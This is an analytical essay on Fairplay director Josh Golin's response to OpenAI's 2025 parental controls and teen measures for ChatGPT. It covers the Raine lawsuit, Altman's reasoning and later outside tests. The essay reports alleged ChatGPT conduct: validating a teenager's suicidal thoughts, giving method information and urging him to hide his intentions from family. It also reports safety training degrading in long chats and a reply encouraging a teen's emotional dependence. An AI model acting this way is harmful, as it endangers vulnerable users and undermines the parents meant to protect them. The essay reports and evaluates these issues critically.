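# Josh Golin's response to OpenAI's 2025 parental controls and teen safety measures for ChatGPT

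## What OpenAI announced for teenagers in 2025, and its reasons

Josh Golin is the executive director of Fairplay, an American nonprofit that campaigns to end marketing to children. He joined as an intern in 2003 and has led it since 2015, according to Fairplay. On 16 September 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced a separate experience for users under 18 and new controls for their parents. Golin responded the same day in a statement from Fairplay (2025). He said that OpenAI should not target ChatGPT at minors "until it is proven safe for them", and that families needed government regulation instead of publicity.

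From 26 August to 29 September 2025, OpenAI published a series of posts setting out the plan that Golin responded to. The first appeared on the day a California couple sued the company over their son's death.

### The Raine lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco after their son Adam died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and that it became his closest confidant within months. It also alleges that ChatGPT's replies validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and urged him to keep his intentions from his family. The Raines blame design choices in GPT-4o, the model he used, rather than a malfunction. These choices include human-like mannerisms, a tendency to agree with the user and a memory that stored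 intimate details. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and they seek damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors.

OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said it "was not caused by ChatGPT", which it said had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). According to OpenAI, Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. OpenAI also attributed the harm to misuse, pointed to terms that bar teenagers from the service without a parent's consent, and invoked Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what others post on them (Lawler, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*, 2025).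 In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the Raines had quoted the chats selectively and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes his objection that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The hundred referrals do little to resolve the dispute on their own, because the Raines acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but allege that it then continued discussing the subject.

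The case has moved slowly since. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined it with eleven other suits in one coordinated proceeding (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. The judge paused all twelve cases until a trial judge for the group was in place. Later that month, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it expected more suits. By August the group had grown to 19, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. Public reports up to early December 2026 show no trial date or verdict for the Raines, so their account remains an allegation. Eight state attorneys general announced their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up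 at OpenAI*, 2026).

### 26 August: the existing safeguards and their weak point

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted that OpenAI's first post came out on the same Tuesday as the lawsuit. In it, the company referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming the Raines.

That post, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), described several layers of protection. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, respond with sympathy and steer the person toward help. ChatGPT directed users in the United States who expressed suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line. Automatic filters called classifiers blocked replies that broke the rules, with stricter settings for minors and people who had not logged in. Human reviewers looked at conversations in which someone seemed to be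 planning to hurt other people, and could refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police at that time, citing privacy.

The company then conceded that these protections work best in short exchanges. It wrote that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. The classifiers had also let some content through because they rated it as less serious than it was. OpenAI was still researching how to make the model respond properly in a new chat after someone had disclosed suicidal intent in an earlier one.

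This is a serious admission, because a person who confides in a chatbot for months tends to build up long conversations. The Raines describe thousands of chats. OpenAI did report that GPT-5, which had become the default model that month, gave at least a quarter fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. However, the post gives only this relative figure and no absolute rate.

OpenAI gave little detail yet about teenagers. It said it had historically defined one ideal way for ChatGPT to behave with all users, and had only later begun adding protections for those it knew to be minors. Parental controls would follow "soon".

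### 2 September: a deadline, and a different model for people in distress

A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI committed to launching the promised parental controls within a month, as part of a 120-day programme of changes. It also said it had begun building tools for families earlier in the year, which would mean the work started before the lawsuit.

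The other main measure applied to users of every age. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI planned to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. In OpenAI's own tests, reasoning models had applied safety guidelines more consistently and been harder to trick. The plan depended on the system detecting the distress, and a week earlier OpenAI had acknowledged that its filters could misjudge how serious a message was.

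OpenAI also said it was being advised by a council of experts on well-being and youth development and a network of more than 250 physicians, over 90 of whom had contributed to its research on mental health. It added that it remained responsible for the decisions.

### 16 September: age prediction and the under-18 experience

Parental controls reach only families who set them up. OpenAI's next announcement was meant to cover everyone else, and it came hours before a Senate hearing on chatbots at which Matthew Raine testified. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI said it was building a system to estimate whether a user is over or under 18. Altman explained in a companion essay that the estimate would draw on how people use ChatGPT, which has a minimum age of 13.

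OpenAI automatically places users whom its system classifies as minors in the under-18 experience, which has stricter rules and blocks graphic sexual content. OpenAI would also train ChatGPT not to flirt with these users or discuss suicide or self-harm with them, even in creative writing. If a minor showed suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents. If it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. For minors, this reversed OpenAI's approach of three weeks earlier, when it kept all self-harm cases from the police for privacy reasons.

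OpenAI admitted that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age". When the system has too little information or its age estimate is uncertain, it applies the under-18 experience, and an adult placed there by mistake can prove their age to get out. OpenAI deliberately chose to risk annoying some adults, and perhaps making them show an identity document, rather than risk leaving teenagers without the protections. But the rule applies only when the system detects uncertainty. If it classifies a 15-year-old as an adult with high confidence, nothing in the design corrects the mistake, and the teenager has little reason to report it.

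None of this was in operation yet. In September 2025, OpenAI called parental controls the most reliable tool for families in the meantime. It also added blackout hours, during which a teenager could not use ChatGPT, to the list of controls. Fairplay headed its statement "ChatGPT for Teens", but OpenAI did not launch a product under that name until 18 August 2026. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, describe that product as a mode that starts automatically for known or suspected teenagers.

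### 29 September: the parental controls

OpenAI released the parental controls on schedule. According to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025), either the parent or the teenager can invite the other to connect their accounts, and the other must accept. The parent can then manage the teenager's settings from the parent's own account. The teenager can disconnect the accounts at any time; the parent is notified but cannot prevent it.

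| Setting | After linking | What the parent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Less graphic content, fewer viral challenges and extreme beauty ideals, less sexual, romantic or violent roleplay | On automatically | Turn it off (the teenager cannot) |
| Quiet hours, the new name for blackout hours | No limit | Choose times when ChatGPT is unavailable |
| Voice mode, memory, image generation | Available | Turn off each one |
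| Use of the teenager's chats to train OpenAI's models | Allowed | Opt out |
| Safety notifications | On | Opt out |

OpenAI had twice promised a switch for chat history as well. The launch post lists only the one for memory.

Safety notifications begin with automated systems that look for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case, and if they see acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message and push alert. It shares only what the parent needs to protect the teenager. The human review should filter out some false alarms, but it takes time, and OpenAI set no limit on how long it could last. The company expected some mistaken alerts but preferred them to staying silent. It had not yet decided when to call emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

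OpenAI acknowledged that its guardrails are "not foolproof and can be bypassed" by someone who is trying to, and it advised parents to talk with their children about healthy use. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that OpenAI had consulted, called the controls "a good starting point" in a comment OpenAI published with the launch.

The Raines had asked the court for much more than OpenAI announced: mandatory age verification, parental consent, compulsory reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI's alerts and controls cover part of that list, but they require a linked account and parents can switch them off. Its age prediction is an estimate, with verification only for some users. OpenAI announced no outside audits and no automatic end to conversations.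 Its terms already required parental consent, and the company relied on that clause in court two months later, but none of its posts from these weeks describes a way to check that a parent has agreed.

### Altman's argument

OpenAI explained its reasons most fully in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), the essay that accompanied its age prediction plan. Altman starts from three principles and acknowledges that they conflict.

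The first is privacy. People tell AI systems things they would otherwise tell a doctor or lawyer, and Altman wants the law to give those conversations the same protection. He allows exceptions for the gravest risks, such as a threat to someone's life or a massive cyberattack, which human reviewers may examine. The second is freedom, which the company describes internally as "Treat our adult users like adults". ChatGPT should not flirt much by default, but it should if an adult asks. It should not explain how to commit suicide, but it should help an adult write a story about a character who does.

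For teenagers, Altman puts a third principle, safety, ahead of the other two because, he says, the technology is new and powerful and minors need "significant protection". He forbids minors both the flirtation and the story that he would allow adults. Having separate rules depends on age prediction. Under a single set of rules, OpenAI could not give adults more freedom without also giving it to 14-year-olds, or protect 14-year-olds without restricting adults. To tell the two groups apart, OpenAI has to estimate everyone's age, including adults', and may ask for identification in some cases or countries. Altman calls this a privacy compromise and "a worthy tradeoff".

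Altman's argument is coherent, but he mostly asserts that the balance is right. He does not estimate how many adults the system would misjudge or how much harm the stricter rules would prevent, and he mentions talks with experts without saying what they advised. The controls OpenAI launched two weeks later also did not fully follow his ranking of safety over freedom for teenagers, since they let teenagers decline the invitation or unlink the account afterwards.

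Altman also assumes that people aged 13 and over should be able to use ChatGPT. OpenAI had given its reasons on 2 September, when it described young people as "AI natives" for whom the technology offers "real opportunities for support, learning, and creativity", but it cited no evidence that ChatGPT was safe for them.

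## Golin's case against the announcement

Golin disputed that assumption. He made his case on 16 September 2025 in two short texts: the Fairplay statement and a set of remarks to the Associated Press, which O'Brien (2025), in *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach’*, published the next day. Between them they contain five claims:

- Calling something a teen version does not make it safe for teenagers.
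- OpenAI should not aim ChatGPT at minors until it has proved the product safe for them.
- OpenAI had said nothing about limiting the data it collects from teenagers or ChatGPT's human-like features, the design choices that make a chatbot seem like a person or a friend.
- The plan left parents to do the work of keeping teenagers safe.
- OpenAI timed the announcement to undermine a Senate hearing and stall regulation.

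These claims need different kinds of evidence. Readers can check the charge of silence against OpenAI's posts, but the demand for proof depends on a view about who should bear the risk of a new product.

### The Senate hearing and the timing

A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, chaired by Josh Hawley, held the hearing a few hours after OpenAI's announcement. Matthew Raine testified, as did two other parents, Megan Garcia and a Texas mother who appeared as Jane Doe. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot from Character Technologies, and she said the company had designed its chatbots "to seem human, to gain his trust". Doe said her son was in residential treatment after using the same company's product. Both women had sued the company.

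Two experts joined them, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and Mitchell Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, who set out his evidence in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). According to Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots*, their organisations asked for age verification, company liability and mandatory safety testing. Hawley said he had invited executives from Meta and other companies, and he challenged those who did not attend to defend their products under oath. OpenAI made its case that day in blog posts rather than at the hearing.

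Golin called the announcement "a cynical attempt" to undermine the hearing. He told the Associated Press that companies facing a damaging hearing commonly make a big, splashy announcement just before it, a tactic he said Meta "uses all the time." The comparison implies that OpenAI was copying social media companies by giving reporters news of reform to cover alongside the testimony and lawmakers a reason to wait. O'Brien quotes no particular example of Meta doing this. Golin made a similar criticism when OpenAI published a child safety blueprint the following spring. In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), he said the company was following "the same old playbook" and that Altman, like Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, was offering half-measures to quiet public anger.

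Some of the circumstances fit his account. Age prediction was still in development and had no launch date, so nothing about the product required OpenAI to announce it that morning. But OpenAI had already promised parental controls twice, and its post of 16 September described them as "previously shared". The new items were age prediction, blackout hours, the stricter rules for minors and the plan to contact the authorities in an emergency. OpenAI had also said on 2 September that it would report its progress over the next 120 days, and a post two weeks later fits that schedule too.

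The announcement's timing cannot establish OpenAI's motive. A company can choose a date for its publicity value and still intend to carry out the plan, and OpenAI did launch the parental controls 13 days later. Vaishnavi J, a former head of youth policy at Meta who now advises companies on youth safety, wrote in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025) that lawsuits and bad headlines had forced OpenAI to act, but that it still deserved some credit for its candour about the trade-offs. Internal records might show why OpenAI chose 16 September, but Golin cited none.

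If OpenAI hoped to overshadow the testimony, it had little success with O'Brien or Axios. Both led with the parents and gave the announcement a few lines. Hawley kept pressing for a law that would let victims sue technology companies. Whether Golin is also right that OpenAI wanted to stall Congress depends on how the company has responded to actual bills.

### The teen label, data and human-like features

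Golin is right that a label proves nothing. OpenAI went beyond a label by describing different rules for minors, but it gave no evidence that the rules would work. It published neither an error rate for age prediction nor any test of the under-18 experience. Vaishnavi J asked how accurate the system needed to be, given that it could mistake a 13-year-old for an adult, and how parents or teenagers could contest a mistake. She also argued that the industry's usual metrics, such as daily users and time spent, are poor measures of safety. A chatbot can encourage an unhealthy dependency without producing a message that a moderator would remove.

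None of this is a reason to oppose a separate version for teenagers. Torney and Radesky, writing about the product OpenAI launched in August 2026, called distinct experiences for minors the right direction and asked for evidence that the protections worked.

Golin overstates OpenAI's silence. The day of his statement, Altman ruled out flirtatious talk with minors, which limits one human-like feature. OpenAI also repeated that parents would be able to disable memory, which lets ChatGPT carry details about a user from one conversation into later ones. Memory is relevant to both parts of Golin's complaint because it stores personal information and makes a chatbot seem to know the user.

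A narrower version of the charge is stronger, because flirtation is only one way for a chatbot to seem human. Vaishnavi J listed constant availability, persistent memory and "unflagging agreeableness" as product choices that make chatbots feel like companions. In its posts of 16 September, OpenAI set no limit on agreeableness and did not mention chatbots that claim to have feelings, which it addressed in later rules.

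When Altman defended privacy, he meant protecting conversations from outsiders and from OpenAI's own employees. He did not propose collecting less data from teenagers, and age prediction relies on their data. The screenshot that OpenAI published with the parental controls on 29 September shows memory and model training both switched on. These settings control whether ChatGPT uses saved memories in its replies and whether chats help to improve future models, but neither stops OpenAI from collecting the conversations.

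The default matters because many families will never change it. Prinstein told the senators that most adolescents cannot give meaningful consent to the data practices of AI companies. The APA recommends strong privacy protections by default, with data shared only after an informed choice to allow it. OpenAI's settings instead required families to opt out, and the default for training has since been inconsistent. OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed training as off by default at the start of August 2026. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* listed it as on in September, as did OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* in late November, without explaining the difference. All three listed memory as on by default, although the two later guides note exceptions in some regions.

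Golin has since made this part of his case more precise. He told Engadget in August 2026 that memory was among "the most attachment-driving design features" of ChatGPT, and that the less a chatbot remembers, the less likely it is to form a relationship with a user. Engadget cited a Drexel University study that appears to support him. It named memory and personalisation as features that make it hard for young people to pull away from a chatbot. Brendan Bouffard, a lawyer at Fairplay, objected that month that the teen version did not restrict long-term memory unless a parent used the controls. Canadian Lawyer's *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* quotes him calling the lack of automatic protections "a major gap in safety". This objection is stronger than the original one because OpenAI cannot answer it by pointing to the parental controls.

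### The argument for proof of safety

Golin's central demand would stand even if he were wrong about OpenAI's timing and its silence. He told the Associated Press that companies should not be free to run "uncontrolled experiments on kids" merely because they have enormous resources, when the effects on children's development could be so far-reaching. Spelled out, his argument has three premises:

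1. Minors are especially vulnerable to harm from chatbots.
2. Nobody yet knows how chatbots affect their development, and the effects could be serious.
3. A company that wants to expose vulnerable people to unknown and possibly serious risks must first show that its product is safe for them.

The conclusion is that OpenAI should not target ChatGPT at minors until it has shown this.

Much of the support for the claim about vulnerability comes from Prinstein's testimony. He explained that the brain regions that drive a craving for attention and approval mature rapidly when puberty begins, while the prefrontal cortex, which restrains impulses and weighs long-term risks, does not fully mature until the mid-20s. A chatbot that is always available and nearly always agrees gives a teenager steady approval. Prinstein also cited early research suggesting that young people are more likely to confide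 in AI than in trusted adults, and more likely to trust what it tells them.

There is little evidence on long-term effects, and Golin's argument depends on this. Prinstein acknowledged that technology was moving far faster than research and that some of the papers he cited were preliminary. Studies of adolescents link using AI for companionship with greater loneliness and worse mental health, but they looked at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether chatbot use causes loneliness or results from it. Among adults, some research finds that AI companions relieve loneliness in the short term, while other studies that followed people over time suggest that the companions eventually deepen it.

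The premise that companies should have to show a chatbot is safe before releasing it to children is a moral claim, and most of the disagreement is about whether to accept it. Drug makers already have to show that their medicines are safe before selling them, but software makers generally face no such rule. Golin argues that chatbots used by children should be treated more like medicines because they could harm a child's development, and that harm may be hard to repair. Someone who expects the harm to be rare or easy to correct will see less reason to make companies wait.

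Golin also leaves it unclear what he wants OpenAI to stop doing. To stop "targeting" minors could mean not marketing ChatGPT to them or building a version for them, while still letting them use it, or it could mean barring them completely. His later comments suggest he favors barring them, at least from Meta's products. In April 2026 he said Meta should "pull the plug on chatbots for minors". In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* of October 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute asked OpenAI both to pause marketing its teen product and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer them a safe experience.

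One objection to Golin's case is that he named no standard of proof in September 2025. He did not say which tests ChatGPT would have to pass, what rate of harmful replies would be low enough, or who would judge the results. Taken literally, his demand for proof of safety is impossible to meet, since no product with hundreds of millions of users is free of harm.

The closest thing to a reply came almost a year later, when Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reported that the experts it interviewed all wanted extensive independent testing before anyone recommended the product to families. Golin was one of the people Engadget spoke to about the launch. Independent testing would keep OpenAI from being the sole judge, but the proposal still sets no standard for passing. The tests could cover the kinds of conversations Vaishnavi J's firm simulates,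 such as a teenager disclosing self-harm or asking the chatbot to keep a secret from adults.

Testing before release also cannot show how ChatGPT affects teenagers' development, which is Golin's main worry, because those effects may appear only after years of use. Researchers could follow small groups whose families had agreed to take part, but OpenAI might replace the model several times before they finished. Prinstein also warned against a "sweeping experiment" on young people, but he drew a more modest conclusion. He asked Congress for independent testing before release and protective default settings, and argued that existing research on adolescence was enough to act on without waiting for long-term studies.

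Another objection is that teenagers already use chatbots and might lose help if they were cut off. More than 70% of American teenagers have used chatbots for companionship and half do so regularly, according to a Common Sense Media study that O'Brien cites. Nearly a third use a chatbot every day, and ChatGPT is by far the most popular, according to Pew Research Center figures in Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'*. Vaishnavi J warned that a lonely teenager who gets a flat refusal from a chatbot may look for comfort in riskier places. She was writing about individual replies, but the same could happen to a teenager who loses access altogether.

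The usage figures can support either side. They show how many teenagers might miss ChatGPT and how many are taking part in what Golin calls an experiment, but they do not show that ChatGPT helps teenagers. Golin would still need to explain why teenagers would be safer with whatever they turned to instead, and neither he nor Fairplay appears to have done so publicly.

To keep out 15-year-olds, OpenAI would also have to estimate everyone's age or ask for documents, so Golin's demand could conflict with his wish for less data collection. Vaishnavi J noted that predicting age from behaviour comes close to surveillance, while collecting less data can make the prediction less accurate. She pointed to methods that might ease the conflict, such as estimating age on the user's own device. A ban would also be harder on adults whom OpenAI wrongly classifies as minors. They now get a restricted ChatGPT,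 but under a ban they would have no access until they proved their age. A teenager mistaken for an adult would get the unrestricted version either way.

Golin could avoid this problem by asking OpenAI only to stop marketing to minors and designing for them. But then teenagers who kept using ChatGPT would get the adult version, with fewer protections than OpenAI was proposing. He doesn't address this dilemma in either of his September texts, and no later public reply from him or Fairplay is known.

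### The burden on parents

Golin said OpenAI was "still relying on parents to manage teens' experiences" instead of making the platform safe. That description was fair for the months before age prediction was ready.

Testimony at the hearing suggested why many families would not use the parental controls. Raine said that he and his wife had seen ChatGPT as a study tool and that its dangers "were not on our radar whatsoever", Axios reported. Jane Doe said that many parents had not had time to catch up with what the companies were doing. Parents who see no danger have little reason to link their account to their child's. Prinstein said that most parents have used social media themselves but have no such experience with chatbots. He also cited an unpublished study in which 10 to 20% of children under 13 used generative AI on their devices despite parental controls or monitoring apps. In August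 2026, Golin told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents do not use parental controls, in a comment that Slashdot relayed.

Golin later made almost the same objection to a parental tool from Meta. In April 2026 Meta began letting parents see which topics their teenagers ask its chatbot about, whereas OpenAI's controls let parents change settings but do not show them what a teenager talks about, apart from safety notifications. In Fairplay's *Statement on Meta Allowing Parents to See Topics Their Teens Ask Meta* (2026), Golin accused Meta of making parents monitor and protect their children "rather than building a safe product to begin with", and of adding to their "already full plates". He also cited a report that Fairplay had co-authored, which found that nearly two-thirds of the safety tools Meta advertised for teenagers on Instagram did not work or did not exist. That finding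 is a reason to distrust Meta's tools in particular, but the complaint about burden would apply even to parental controls that worked perfectly.

Others regard parents as essential. When OpenAI launched the controls, Torney said they work best alongside regular conversations, clear family rules and "active involvement" in what a teenager does online. Prinstein wanted the most protective settings to be the default, but also wanted caregivers to have tools for setting boundaries. A parent may know that a child is grieving or being bullied, which no default setting can take into account. Golin's objection is persuasive if a company offers parental controls in place of a safe product, but much weaker if it offers them in addition to one.

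OpenAI later adopted much the same standard. When it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, said the aim was to "make sure that this is safe, even if you don't use parental controls" (JC Post, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for teens, a more age-appropriate chatbot*, 2026).

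## Whether the safeguards protected teenagers

When Golin called for proof of safety in September 2025, OpenAI had not yet carried out most of its plan. It did so over the following year, which allowed others to check how well the plan worked. OpenAI published its own measurements, mostly of how ChatGPT replies to people in distress. The most detailed outside test came in October 2026 from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which compared ChatGPT before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens.

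### OpenAI's measurements of crisis handling

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65 to 80%. The reduction was 65% for suicide and self-harm and about 80% for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI estimated these figures from real use, comparing the update with the version of GPT-5 released that August. A reply counted as unsatisfactory if it did not fully comply with OpenAI's own guides to good and bad responses, which outside clinicians had reviewed.

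OpenAI also ran an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which the share of compliant replies rose from 77% to 91%. It had clinicians rate replies on the same subject, and they found 52% fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. Across all the topics, raters reached the same verdict 71 to 77% of the time.

The improvement appeared with all three methods, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one test. But OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and published no failure rate for ordinary use. Even a low failure rate would matter because so many people use ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, they would number 1.5 million of the billion weekly users it claimed by September 2026. OpenAI did not separate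 teenagers from adults in any of these figures.

After the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its protections could fail as a conversation grew or when a user started a new one, and in May 2026 it tried to address this. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can use them to recognise that a request that looks harmless in a new chat may be dangerous from this user. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says it uses them only for serious safety concerns.

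In OpenAI's internal tests in May, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% where the warning signs were spread over several conversations. OpenAI gave no starting rates. In October it had reported that its models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations. A rate that high cannot rise by half, so the May tests must have used harder cases or a different measure. Readers can therefore infer little from these percentages about how often ChatGPT fails real users.

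There were no results specific to minors until August 2026, when OpenAI published *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, its first system card (a technical report on a model) with dedicated under-18 evaluations. These evaluations test whether the model's replies on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content meet standards for teenagers. They do not test whether a parent receives an alert or whether age prediction identifies a child.

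### What ChatGPT for Teens added

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the launch post of 18 August, lists safety notifications about eating disorders, reminders to take breaks and warnings before a teenager uploads a sensitive image. For homework, it describes a study mode that gives hints and questions instead of answers, and Study Hours, which let a parent or teenager choose when study mode is on by default.

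The new rules on human-like features relate most directly to Golin's 2025 objection. In *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, OpenAI had already instructed its models to take extra care with romantic roleplay and to encourage offline relationships. The August rules also forbid romantic language outside roleplay, encouragement of emotional dependence and any suggestion that ChatGPT has feelings or consciousness. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said the company had identified cues that might lead a teenager to "develop a relationship to it", as Ortutay reported in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

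On paper, this answers much of Golin's complaint about human-like features, but less of his complaint about data. The objection from Fairplay's lawyer Brendan Bouffard, which Canadian Lawyer reported, still applied. OpenAI had restricted what ChatGPT could claim about itself, but not, by default, what it could remember about a teenager. Torney and Radesky noted a similar tension in the new personalisation settings, which let teenagers make the chatbot warmer and more enthusiastic.

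In *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Golin said that some of the measures looked like a step in the right direction "on paper". His main objection was that nobody could hold OpenAI to them. He added that the company's existing restrictions on suicide, violence and drug use either did not work or eroded over time.

### Crisis replies before and after the launch

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 7 October 2026, tested some of these claims with more than 4,000 prompts. Testers sent about half between 13 July and 17 August, then repeated them on the same kinds of accounts between 25 August and 28 September. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers recorded what ChatGPT offered in reply to those 201 on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

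| What the reply offered | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals is based on its 74% referral rate. That is a poor result, but the problem predates the new mode. ChatGPT missed 23% before the launch, or about six fewer prompts out of 201.

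The drop in hotline referrals is larger and varies widely by topic. On depression prompts, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, although the share offering at least one resource stayed at 88%. The institute requires 95%, and ChatGPT fell short on three of the institute's five most severe categories of harm. For substance use, hotline referrals rose from 4% to 58%.

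Before the launch, nearly every reply to these prompts contained a follow-up question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, 13% of replies did. The replies also became shorter but harder to read, going from about an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level.

Despite these figures, clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT generally refused to provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. Its more common failure was that it did not connect teenagers with help.

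The institute acknowledged that it could not separate the effect of the teen mode from changes to the underlying model. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August, and that update may well have caused part of the difference. The institute also did not calculate how consistently its raters scored the replies, and it ran every test from accounts based in the San Francisco Bay Area.

OpenAI responded that its own, larger data showed more hotline resources reaching users under 18 over the period, as Fried reported in *Not safe for kids* (2026). Both findings could be true, because the number of hotline messages can rise when more teenagers use ChatGPT or when it offers hotlines to people who do not need them. The institute found clear over-referral in replies to prompts about ADHD. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 such prompts, none of which the clinicians thought required one. To rebut the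 institute, OpenAI would need to publish the share of teenagers in crisis who received a referral.

### Whether ChatGPT stopped acting like a friend

The one consistent safeguard the institute found was that ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, both before and after the launch. OpenAI deserves credit for that protection, but the August changes did not produce it.

The new rules on friendship and feelings had much less visible effect. The institute sent ChatGPT 168 prompts about everyday teenage life from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most replies hardly changed. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered "You don't have to stop talking to me" in both periods. ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when a tester described a risk from another person, but rarely did when the concern was the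 teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

Some of the institute's examples are less worrying. ChatGPT said its favourite colour was deep blue, which implies a preference but is unlikely to make anyone dependent. The institute also objected to phrases such as "I understand" in conversations about mental health, where colder language might put off a teenager who needs help. But the repeated answer about talking too much is close to what OpenAI said it would prevent. Torney told Harrison Dupré, for *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026), that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one.

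### Safety notifications and other parental controls

The first outside tests found that alerts to parents were far too slow. Common Sense Media (2025) reported in October that the alerts frequently arrived more than 24 hours after a conversation about suicide or self-harm. In its November retest, some took more than 48 hours and others never came, Torney told Engadget. The Family Online Safety Institute, another nonprofit, also found that month that the parental controls were slow to take effect, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

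By August 2026, OpenAI was aiming to alert parents within an hour. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, said full-time employees reviewed all flagged content before any alert went out. Golin doubted that OpenAI had hired enough reviewers. He asked how many chats it flagged each day, how many people reviewed them and how long they spent on each.

The Youth AI Safety Institute then tested what triggers an alert. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and played four fictional teenagers in crises involving suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and all contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

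Accounts that testers had used for weeks did produce a few alerts. Two arrived before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. Two more arrived after the launch, both within an hour of testing on the subject. The institute concluded that alerts seemed to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than the severity of a single conversation.

OpenAI rejected the result, saying that most of the testing might have ended before the parental controls were active, "making their findings inaccurate", according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). When OpenAI reviewed a draft of the assessment, it told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. OpenAI has since added this to its help pages. The institute found that it had linked some accounts for less than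 three hours and others for longer, and stood by its interpretation.

OpenAI's objection weakens the institute's explanation more than its finding. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of history and far more time to finish linking, and either could explain the difference. The accounts linked for more than three hours count against the objection, but the institute did not say how many there were or whether the three hours had passed before the conversations began. Repeating the test on accounts linked a day earlier would help settle the question. Parents who linked an account during a crisis would still have had no protection for several hours, and OpenAI had not told them this.

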